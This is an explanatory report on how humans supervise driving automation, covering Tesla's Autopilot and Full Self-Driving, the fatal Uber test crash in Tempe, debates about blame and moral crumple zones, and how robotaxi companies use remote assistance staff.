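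Since October 2026, Tesla has called the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Lambert (2026) explains in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that the German transport ministry considered the old name misleading because the system does not take over the full driving task. Tesla offered to change it, and Germany is backing approval across the European Union. They also agreed that the car may exceed the speed limit by up to 10 per cent, whereas the version approved in the Netherlands allows up to 50 per cent. The driver is responsible for the speed with both versions. In October, Tesla's German page named eight EU countries for the system and still ended with a section titled "The future is autonomous".

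In the United States, Tesla still sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under that name, for $99 a month. According to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026), the company has promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027. For now, every private owner has to supervise the system, and only Tesla's separate taxi service operates without a driver.

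### Failures that come without a warning

A Level 3 car must issue a takeover request when it needs the human. A Tesla sounds a chime when it detects that it can no longer steer, but its software can also make mistakes it doesn't detect. The driver must then notice the mistake from the car's behaviour alone. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes an incident in August 2026 in which, according to the driver, the latest version failed to stop at an active level crossing and nearly drove into a train.

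A rough calculation shows how hard it is to catch such an error. Suppose a car approaching a crossing at 50 km/h normally begins to brake gently, at 3 m/s², 32 metres before the stop line, but this time doesn't. An alert driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs 28 metres to stop. That leaves about four metres, or a third of a second, to conclude that the software has failed. A cautious driver must therefore brake before knowing whether the car would have done so, and will often interrupt software that was working properly.

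Tesla's instructions likewise tell owners never to assume that the car will stop at a junction, and the American edition of its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* adds that the car "can suddenly swerve even when driving conditions appear normal". Guy Mangiamele, whose company tests new car technology, says in Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* that he expects an error after perhaps 500 or 1,000 miles. For someone who drives 13,000 miles a year, that would mean an error every two to four weeks, and the driver has to be ready for it at any moment.

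Drivers can also lose track of whether the system is on. Kyle Shanahan, a San Francisco football coach who had used Full Self-Driving for years, thought the system was on when he bent down for his phone. It was off, and his car veered into oncoming traffic. The planners of the 1990s automated highway had feared this kind of mode confusion.

### The Williston crash

The first known death with Autopilot engaged occurred on 7 May 2016 near Williston, Florida. A lorry turned across a divided highway in front of a Model S, which drove under the trailer without braking. Neither Autopilot nor the driver detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky, according to Tesla's statement in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016).

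The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue regulations, reported its findings in 2017. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The board blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the car's driver for inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed to the crash by allowing the driver to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system on roads Tesla had not intended it for.

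The board recommended that six carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged. According to the Florida court's ruling, Tesla did not respond.

### How people supervise

Later researchers put cameras in cars to see how ordinary drivers supervise driving automation. In a 2024 study from the insurers' research body IIHS, 14 people used a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention, roughly one every three miles. Most responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, which stopped the warning from escalating. Over the weeks they learned the pattern of the warnings and fitted other activities around it.

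In a 2021 study of 290 occasions on which Tesla drivers switched Autopilot off, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) researchers found that drivers looked at the road less before they took over than afterwards. In a month-long trial reported in 2020 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, drivers who had got used to a Volvo's lane-centring system were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel when using it as when driving manually.

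Another MIT study is more favourable to Tesla. Lex Fridman and colleagues (2019) followed 21 Teslas over 112,427 miles of Autopilot driving and concluded that the drivers stayed vigilant enough to deal with the difficult situations they met. This is compatible with the other results, since people can look away more often and still respond when they have to. The drivers may also have stayed vigilant because the software of the time often needed correcting. If Google was right that people watch less as automation improves, drivers using today's more capable version may be less vigilant.

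In 2024 NHTSA finished a review of 956 reported crashes involving Autopilot. For 109 of them it had enough data to estimate when the hazard came into view, and in 59 of those an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact. Many of the drivers who crashed therefore had time to act. The figures do not measure how often supervision works, because they omit every occasion on which a driver noticed the hazard and prevented a crash.

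### From the steering wheel to the camera

For years Tesla judged drivers' attention with a sensor that measures whether someone is turning the steering wheel slightly against the motor. The sensor can't detect where the driver is looking, and it can also misjudge whether the driver is holding the wheel. In the 2024 IIHS study, about half the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not applying enough force. Some owners have also hung weights on the wheel to imitate a hand.

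In 2021 Tesla began using the camera above the rear-view mirror to monitor drivers, according to Tom's Guide's *Tesla warning*. A camera can track the driver's head and eyes and detect a phone in their hand, but it cannot establish whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about the traffic. Tesla warns in the Dutch-market edition of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* that the monitoring may fail to alert an inattentive driver, and that the absence of a warning does not make it safe to stop paying attention.

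If a driver ignores repeated warnings, the system becomes unavailable for the rest of the trip, which Tesla calls a strikeout. If the driver still doesn't steer, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. Five strikeouts lead to a week's suspension, but the car cancels a strikeout after three and a half days without another. A driver who got one strikeout every four days, or about 90 a year, would therefore never be suspended.

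European law now requires attention monitoring even in cars that people drive themselves. The rule that Popa describes as a mandate for a camera on the driver's face took effect for all new cars in July 2026. Above 50 km/h, the car must warn drivers who have looked away from the road, for example down at a phone, for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, it may wait six seconds. The warning will interrupt a long distraction, but a car at 130 km/h travels 126 metres in the 3.5 seconds before it comes, which is far enough to be dangerous.

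United Nations Regulation No. 171, on driver control assistance systems, deals more specifically with the driver as supervisor. It requires a car with such a system to monitor the driver's hands and eyes to check that the driver remains engaged, and to escalate its warnings if the driver does not respond. During hands-free driving, the car relies mainly on the eyes.

### Autonowashing

Liza Dixon, a researcher on human–machine interaction, named the gap between promise and instruction in *Autonowashing* (2020). She modelled the word on "greenwashing" and applied it to claims that misrepresent how much human supervision a partly automated product needs. Dixon argues that inflated claims lead drivers to trust a system beyond its abilities, so they supervise it less and are slower to notice when it fails. Journalists can spread the same impression. For example, Scientific American's *What the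 First Driverless Car Fatality Means for Self-Driving Tech* described the Williston car as being in "self-driving mode".

There is some evidence that a system's name affects what drivers think it can do. In an IIHS survey of about 2,000 drivers in 2019, 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of four other manufacturers' system names. NHTSA also concluded that the name "Autopilot" suggests drivers are not in control. In Tesla's own survey in Germany, a smaller share, 47 of 675 drivers (7 per cent), thought the car could drive itself. Both surveys measured beliefs, and neither shows that a different name would have prevented crashes.

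Some people use Tesla's driver assistance to make up for an impairment, even though a Level 2 car relies on its driver to catch its errors. Tesla reposted a testimonial from a man with cerebral palsy who said Full Self-Driving let him go wherever he wanted and called the system "a guardian angel". A 72-year-old owner who sees poorly at night credits her Tesla with saving a pedestrian. Both may have benefited, but supervising the car still requires the abilities that their impairments limit.

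After the Williston crash, Tesla pointed out that the car reminds drivers to keep their hands on the wheel each time they engage Autopilot. It also said the data was "unequivocal" that Autopilot with driver oversight was safer than purely manual driving, according to WRAL TechWire.

Autopilot does issue reminders, but the observed drivers learned to respond to them without necessarily watching the road. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief supporting Tesla, *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), cites an article on why warning labels may be pointless.

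The 2016 safety data were ambiguous. Tesla compared one death in 130 million Autopilot miles with an American average of one in 94 million. At the average rate, 1.4 deaths would have been expected over the Autopilot miles. A single death is statistically compatible with a true rate from about a fiftieth of the average to four times it. The comparison was also unequal, because Autopilot miles came from new, expensive cars, mostly on highways, while the average included motorcycles, old cars and every kind of road.

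Tesla now claims that Full Self-Driving is "7x safer" than human drivers. This figure draws on far more mileage, so chance is a smaller concern, but according to Tesla's footnote it still uses an estimated American average for comparison. A fair test would compare similar drivers in similar cars on the same roads, with and without the system. The closest independent work to such a test, by IIHS and its affiliated insurance-data institute in 2024, found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes in Nissan and BMW cars. Those systems did much less than Full Self-Driving does today, so Tesla may be right about its own product. Even then, the result would reflect the software and an alert human working together, so it would not show that the human can relax.

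### Benavides v. Tesla

The most important court case about this role arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot was limited to 45 mph on such a road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62 mph (100 km/h) while the car continued to steer. He dropped his phone, and when he reached down for it, the car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the Chevrolet.

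The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. About 46 metres and 1.65 seconds before the crash, it displayed a notice that Autopilot was aborting. McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." If he had been, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at that speed.

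McGee testified that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs and that he expected the car not to hit a parked vehicle. In three months of ownership he had received 23 strikeouts, many less than ten minutes apart. He had often cleared one by pulling over and shifting into Park and back into Drive, then continued with Autopilot. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. It also let owners engage Autopilot on roads like this one, although it told them in the manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads.

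Tesla's strategy in such cases has been to blame the driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. That strategy had worked in an earlier trial, where the driver had been drinking. This time the victims were bystanders, and in August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial (Electrek, 2026).

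Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs based their case on three missing features: a block on using Autopilot outside suitable roads, camera-based driver monitoring, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies in its brief that these features were not standard in 2019, that more automatic braking would have caused false alarms, and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash.

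The first point is true of the market as a whole, but since 2017 Cadillac had been selling a system that had a camera and worked only on mapped highways. The argument about causation is stronger. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and he might have reached for his phone in any car. One of them, Mary Cummings, thought Tesla's later recall remedy would probably have suspended him from Autopilot by that day, but admitted she could not know whether he would then have left his phone alone. The strikeouts are the best evidence against Tesla, because they gave the company a record of McGee failing to supervise the car.

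Madeleine Elish coined "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they barely control. McGee had more control than that, because his foot was on the accelerator. In another crash, a Texas driver pressed the accelerator all the way down before his Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that he had overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

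The punitive damages are more vulnerable on appeal than the split of fault. Capriel's *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* (2025) reports that in February 2025 a Florida state court barred punitive damages in a suit over another 2019 death, because the driver's widow had not shown that Tesla likely knew its system would cause death or serious injury. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible at all. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the judgment thrown out or the punitive award limited to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce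 (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and its latest entry on the case is dated 9 July 2026.

Tesla has settled other cases before trial, including one in September 2026 over a crash in California. A Model S with Autopilot on had hit a parked fire engine at about 70 mph, killing the driver. The judge had allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) ("Tesla settles suit over 2023 Autopilot death, avoiding a jury trial"). Because the parties reached a confidential settlement, the court did not rule on how much a carmaker must do to keep drivers attentive while they supervise the system.

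### Regulating the name and the car

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative law judge agreed in December 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department instead gave the company time to change its marketing, and in February 2026 it announced that it would not suspend the licences because Tesla had stopped using the name Autopilot to market its cars there. Britain and China also limit such advertising.

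Buyers are also suing Tesla over its Full Self-Driving advertising. Tesla has asked the Ninth Circuit to decertify their class action, arguing that nothing proves every member saw the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

Federal investigators have focused on the car. NHTSA found that Autopilot combined "weak usage controls" with a high degree of control over the car, which encouraged drivers to disengage. Tesla responded in December 2023 with a recall that strengthened the warnings but did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads. The agency then opened an investigation into whether the recall was adequate, noting 20 crashes in cars that had received the fix. It opened another in October 2024 into Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, and a third in October 2025 into reports that the system had run red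 lights and driven on the wrong side of the road.

Outsiders often cannot make such judgements themselves. After a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man in another car, the company confirmed that driver assistance had been engaged. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that the public can see only a redacted version of the company's data.

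## The fatal Uber test crash and the safety driver

Safety drivers do much the same job as Tesla owners who supervise Full Self-Driving, but they are paid and trained for several weeks first. On 18 March 2018, safety driver Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators had the car's data and video of the driver, so the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains far more detail than the public has about most Tesla crashes.

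The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's own software. Uber was aiming for Level 4, but the prototype still needed constant supervision.

### The last six seconds

At 9.58 p.m. the car was driving itself at about 72 km/h along a dry, lit road. Herzberg was crossing from the left, more than 100 metres from the nearest pedestrian crossing. The car's radar detected her when she was still about 107 metres away, but the software kept changing its classification of her:

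| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
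| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software used an object's earlier positions to predict its path. But whenever the classification changed, it discarded those positions and treated Herzberg as an object that had only just appeared. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle would normally travel along its lane. Uber's engineers had not included crossing the road among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. The software could still infer from the movement of someone it classified as a pedestrian that they were crossing, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

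The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid Herzberg, the car would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s², the limit Uber had set. The engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so they had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in any such emergency. During that second, the software would check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator could take over, although the car gave no alert. The car would then brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, as it did 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

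Hard braking would have been worthwhile even if it could not have prevented the collision. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the suppression began. A rough calculation suggests that if it had started braking then, at up to 7 m/s² and as abruptly as Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at about 37 km/h instead of 63 km/h.

Uber also kept the Volvo's own emergency braking switched off during automated driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one command over another if they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. In 17 of them, its standard system avoided her, and in the other three it reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h.

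Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no input from her during the 19 minutes of uninterrupted automated driving before the crash. Before the drive, the cabin camera had filmed her taking a phone from a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. The evidence that she watched the show on the road is the direction of her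 gaze combined with the streaming records.

The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to prevent the crash or make it less severe. The driver could have seen Herzberg when the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and would then have had 1.9 seconds to start braking as hard as possible. This estimate is cautious because it seems to subtract the full 2.1 seconds that a hard stop takes, although a braking car covers only about half as much ground in that time as one that keeps its speed. Based on distance, the driver had about 2.6 seconds to start braking.

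### One operator instead of two

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. That autumn, about five months before the crash, the company gave both jobs to one person. It had installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and with one operator per car it could run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two operators (Fortune, 2019). The second person had also watched the road, and according to the safety board, their presence reminded the driver of what the job was.

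Uber could already detect phone use because each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after somebody had reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors found through these checks that 18 operators had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash. She had received a reward for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

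The division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also did the work of a safety manager, without experience in the field.

Arizona had attracted test fleets by imposing few rules, and a 2015 executive order let companies test without applying for permission. A new order, signed 17 days before the crash, required a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. Uber did not have to submit one because its cars had operators. The state thus treated an operator's presence as a safeguard without asking what the company did to keep the operator attentive. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death.

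Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). It put two people in each car again, left the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second suppression. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. In the three minutes before the Tempe crash, Vasquez had looked down seven times for at least three seconds each, so such a system might well have alerted her in time.

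### Safety driving as work

Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe. It told them to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, to watch both the road and the software, and to record anything unusual on the tablet. They could drive for up to ten hours a day, with a required break after four and a half hours. Vasquez had completed the same 18-kilometre loop 73 times in automated mode. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), she liked to work alone at night, and the new staffing plan gave her the car to herself.

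The operators also had to decide when to leave the car alone. Uber expected them to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something. If they took over too early, the engineers would not learn what the car would have done.

Both observed the same conflict in Berlin during street trials by AutoNOMOS, a research project at the Freie Universität. The project's test car, which its members called MiG, drove along routes they had mapped to within a few centimetres. One member sat behind the wheel as safety driver, and a "co-pilot" in the passenger seat watched a laptop showing what the sensors had detected and what the car planned to do. This let the safety driver keep his eyes on the street while the co-pilot told him whether the car had detected an approaching vehicle.

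One safety driver, Thomas, compared himself to a driving instructor but thought a learner was more predictable. A learner is unlikely to wrench the wheel to one side for no reason, but he could not rule that out with the car. He kept imagining the worst thing the car could do next and asking whether that would be dangerous. Another safety driver, Michael, also watched the traffic behind. If MiG braked suddenly with someone close behind, he would have no time to react, so he took over before such a situation could develop.

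When a driver with the right of way waved MiG through at a junction, the software registered only an obstacle on a road with priority. It would have waited indefinitely, so Michael took over and drove on. On a snowy day, when other drivers had formed two queues because they could not see the lane markings, MiG drove between them in the invisible middle lane. Both argues that the software represented other road users as isolated objects that obey the traffic code. Uber's software relied on a similar assumption about pedestrians, although its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing the road outside crosswalks.

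Michael said he soon came to trust the car and had to remind himself that it was a trial and something unforeseen could go wrong. He considered routine a danger in itself. The Berlin crew had better protection against it than Vasquez did, because they worked in pairs and were researchers who helped develop the car. An odd swerve interested them and gave them something to discuss. The comparison shows how much of the work a second person can do. But both studies looked at a small group of engineers, not hired operators on night shifts, so they cannot show how Vasquez would have behaved with a colleague beside her.

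### Who faced charges

Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and closed its Arizona test programme. The criminal case took more than five years. Maricopa County prosecutors would normally have handled it, but they had worked with Uber before and passed it to a neighbouring county to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and returned the case to Maricopa County, because ruling out a charge against Uber had removed the conflict. She also advised the police to investigate Vasquez further.

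In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison. Road-safety campaigners objected that the charge left out her employer, the car's designers and others who had contributed to the danger, according to Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020). On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation, ABC15 reports.

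### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator with only limited control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish is mainly concerned with public perceptions of blame, but expects them to influence courts and official reports.

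She developed the idea from two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The instrument the operators relied on misled them into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring faults and the designers had not given the control room a direct display of the water level.

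In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning stopped at extreme angles because the computer rejected the readings. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, but Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

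Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, even if nobody could reasonably be expected to understand the situation in that time. If the aircraft then crashes, the pilot is the only component that can have failed. She adds that blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses while its display indicated no dose. The technicians could not have known, the facts emerged slowly, and the manufacturer was blamed.

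### Does it fit Tempe?

The first reactions to Herzberg's death were what Elish would predict. Within about a week, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver, Vasquez, might face charges. When Elish wrote her article, it was still unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at a phone or at the car's screen. Later evidence makes Vasquez a less sympathetic example.

Vasquez had more control than the people in Elish's two main cases. The reactor operators had misleading instruments and the pilots had contradictory alarms, but Vasquez could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen and overridden the software at any moment by braking or steering. Her main duty, which she had accepted, was to watch the road. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, including on a closed course with dummy pedestrians. She also knew that phones were forbidden, a point that Bruce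 Landsberg, the safety board's vice chairman, stressed in his own statement. A trained operator on her 74th lap seems less likely than a private motorist to have misunderstood what the car could do.

Vasquez had no say in most of the decisions that made her lapse so dangerous. Managers removed her colleague from the car and did not watch the camera recordings. Engineers switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and made the car wait a second for her to respond, without alerting her. Uber relied on her as the last safeguard while removing several others, even though, as the NTSB put it, "humans are very poor at this task".

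The board named the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, followed by Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient supervision. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green finds this ranking inexplicable. He argues that if repeated uneventful laps inevitably wear down a driver's vigilance, the board should not have ranked the driver ahead of the company that arranged the laps.

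His objection would be stronger if Vasquez had only let her mind wander. She was already streaming the show before the car reached the public road, so boredom on that trip can't explain why she put it on, though the previous 73 laps may well have. Uber could have foreseen this risk because it had already caught 18 operators with their phones.

The moral crumple zone therefore describes the punishment better than the crash. The board was right that Vasquez neglected her duty, but it also found serious failings at Uber, and only Vasquez received a criminal sentence. Uber faced other consequences, including the settlement and the end of its Arizona tests. A civil jury can divide the fault, as one did between a driver and Tesla. Prosecutors, however, must prove a crime against each defendant separately, and it is easier to prove that one person looked away than that a company's staffing plan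 was criminal.

### Whom people blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how people assign blame for hypothetical crashes. Each car had two drivers, one in charge and one able to intervene, either of which could be a human or a machine, and each crash killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The Tempe crash fits this second case, since the software failed to brake and Vasquez failed to correct it. The researchers warned that juries might be too lenient towards faulty software if they set the standards for such cars.

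Beckers, Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked whether people blame drivers less when automation has made them less able to respond. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, participants divided responsibility between the driver, the vehicle and the manufacturer. They recognised that the driver was less able to avoid the crash but still blamed the driver most. The researchers recommended making the public more aware of how hard it is to take over, but their result suggests that awareness alone may change little.

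*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports the opposite result from a different comparison. Its two studies compared an automated car with a human driving an ordinary one. People took the difficulty of the situation into account for both, but they blamed the automated car more. The machine seems to be blamed less when there is also a human to blame, as one would expect from Elish's idea, but people are evidently not lenient towards machines in general.

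Participants in such experiments read a short description and have nothing at stake, while jurors hear evidence about the company for days or weeks. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's.

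## Robotaxis and their remote staff

Unlike Uber's test car, which had a safety driver, a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel. The company that runs it still employs people to help the software. Some of them work at screens in an office, possibly on another continent, and give guidance when a car's software cannot handle a situation.

### The services in late 2026

Waymo runs the largest American robotaxi service. In September 2026 its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, about 51,000 a day, according to figures from the state's utilities regulator cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the service operates in 15 American cities. Waymo does not disclose how many cars it has in each, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* ("4 million rides a month")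 (Herger, 2026) lists Bloomberg estimates that add up to more than 3,600, including over 1,200 in San Francisco.

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. In China, Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025, or nearly 240,000 a week.

### Advising and driving from afar

Under J3016, staff who only advise a car are giving remote assistance, while staff who steer or brake it over a data link are driving it. Aurora, which operates driverless lorries, allows only assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that staff might advise a lorry about an unusual road closure but have no means of steering or braking it. If nobody answers, the lorry must reach safety by itself, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

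Delay is more dangerous in remote driving than in remote assistance. If pictures take 150 milliseconds to reach a remote driver and commands take as long to return, a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres during that delay, on top of the distance it covers while the driver reacts. A remote assistant's answer can arrive late without causing a collision, provided the software is monitoring the road properly.

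Tesla told Senator Edward Markey in a March 2026 letter that its remote operators may advise the car, change its path or move it a short way forwards or backwards. As a last resort they may drive it, starting from a standstill or near-standstill and going no faster than 10 mph (16 km/h). At that speed, the car travels only 1.3 metres during a delay of 300 milliseconds. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used this only in training.

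When Tesla's Austin service opened, the company also put an employee in the front passenger seat who could order the car to stop. This monitor had the safety driver's tedious job of watching the road, but had no steering wheel. In January 2026 Tesla began to run some cars without a monitor. Its letter describes the service as "fully autonomous" since June 2025, which overstates the cars' autonomy because the service opened with employees on board to stop them.

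Politicians have also blurred the distinction. The Blaze reports that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 about the remote staff: "they provide guidance. They do not remotely drive the vehicles". He also revealed that some of them work in the Philippines. Twelve days later, the Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) asked the Department of Transportation to investigate and called the staff "remote vehicle operators".

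### One request

Suppose a delivery lorry has stopped in a narrow street and a Waymo car comes up behind it. Waymo described the procedure in its own letter to Markey, and in this case it would go roughly like this:

1. The car slows or stops and sends camera images with a question, such as whether it should go round. It may ask even if it could proceed without help.
2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free agent who has a certificate for that kind of question. Agents need different certificates for checking whether a passenger has left a mess and for suggesting a path.
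3. The car keeps watching the street. If the lorry drives off, the car goes on without waiting for an answer. Waymo says the vast majority of requests end in this way, with the car resolving its own question.
4. Otherwise, the agent studies the scene and suggests a path round the lorry. On average the answer arrives "a matter of seconds" after the request.
5. The car compares the path with what its sensors detect. If a cyclist is about to enter the gap, it waits, and it can also reject the path.
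6. The agent returns to the pool, and the next request may come from a car in another city.

At Motional, another robotaxi company, the car typically stops first and proposes a plan, which the agent approves or replaces. If the agent cannot solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

The software drives throughout, so none of this is a handover in the Level 3 sense. The car has to be safe even if nobody answers, although it may be unable to continue its journey.

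### How many people, how far away and how often

Markey had sent 14 questions to seven companies. The answers appear in the companies' letters and in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*:

| Company | Where the remote staff work | One-way delay | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 ms, at worst 500 ms | No |
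| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | No |

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). Half of its agents were in the Philippines. A separate team in the United States handled collisions, the police and towing. Waymo told Markey that its ratio of staff to vehicles was confidential, but the published figures work out to about 43 cars per agent on duty.

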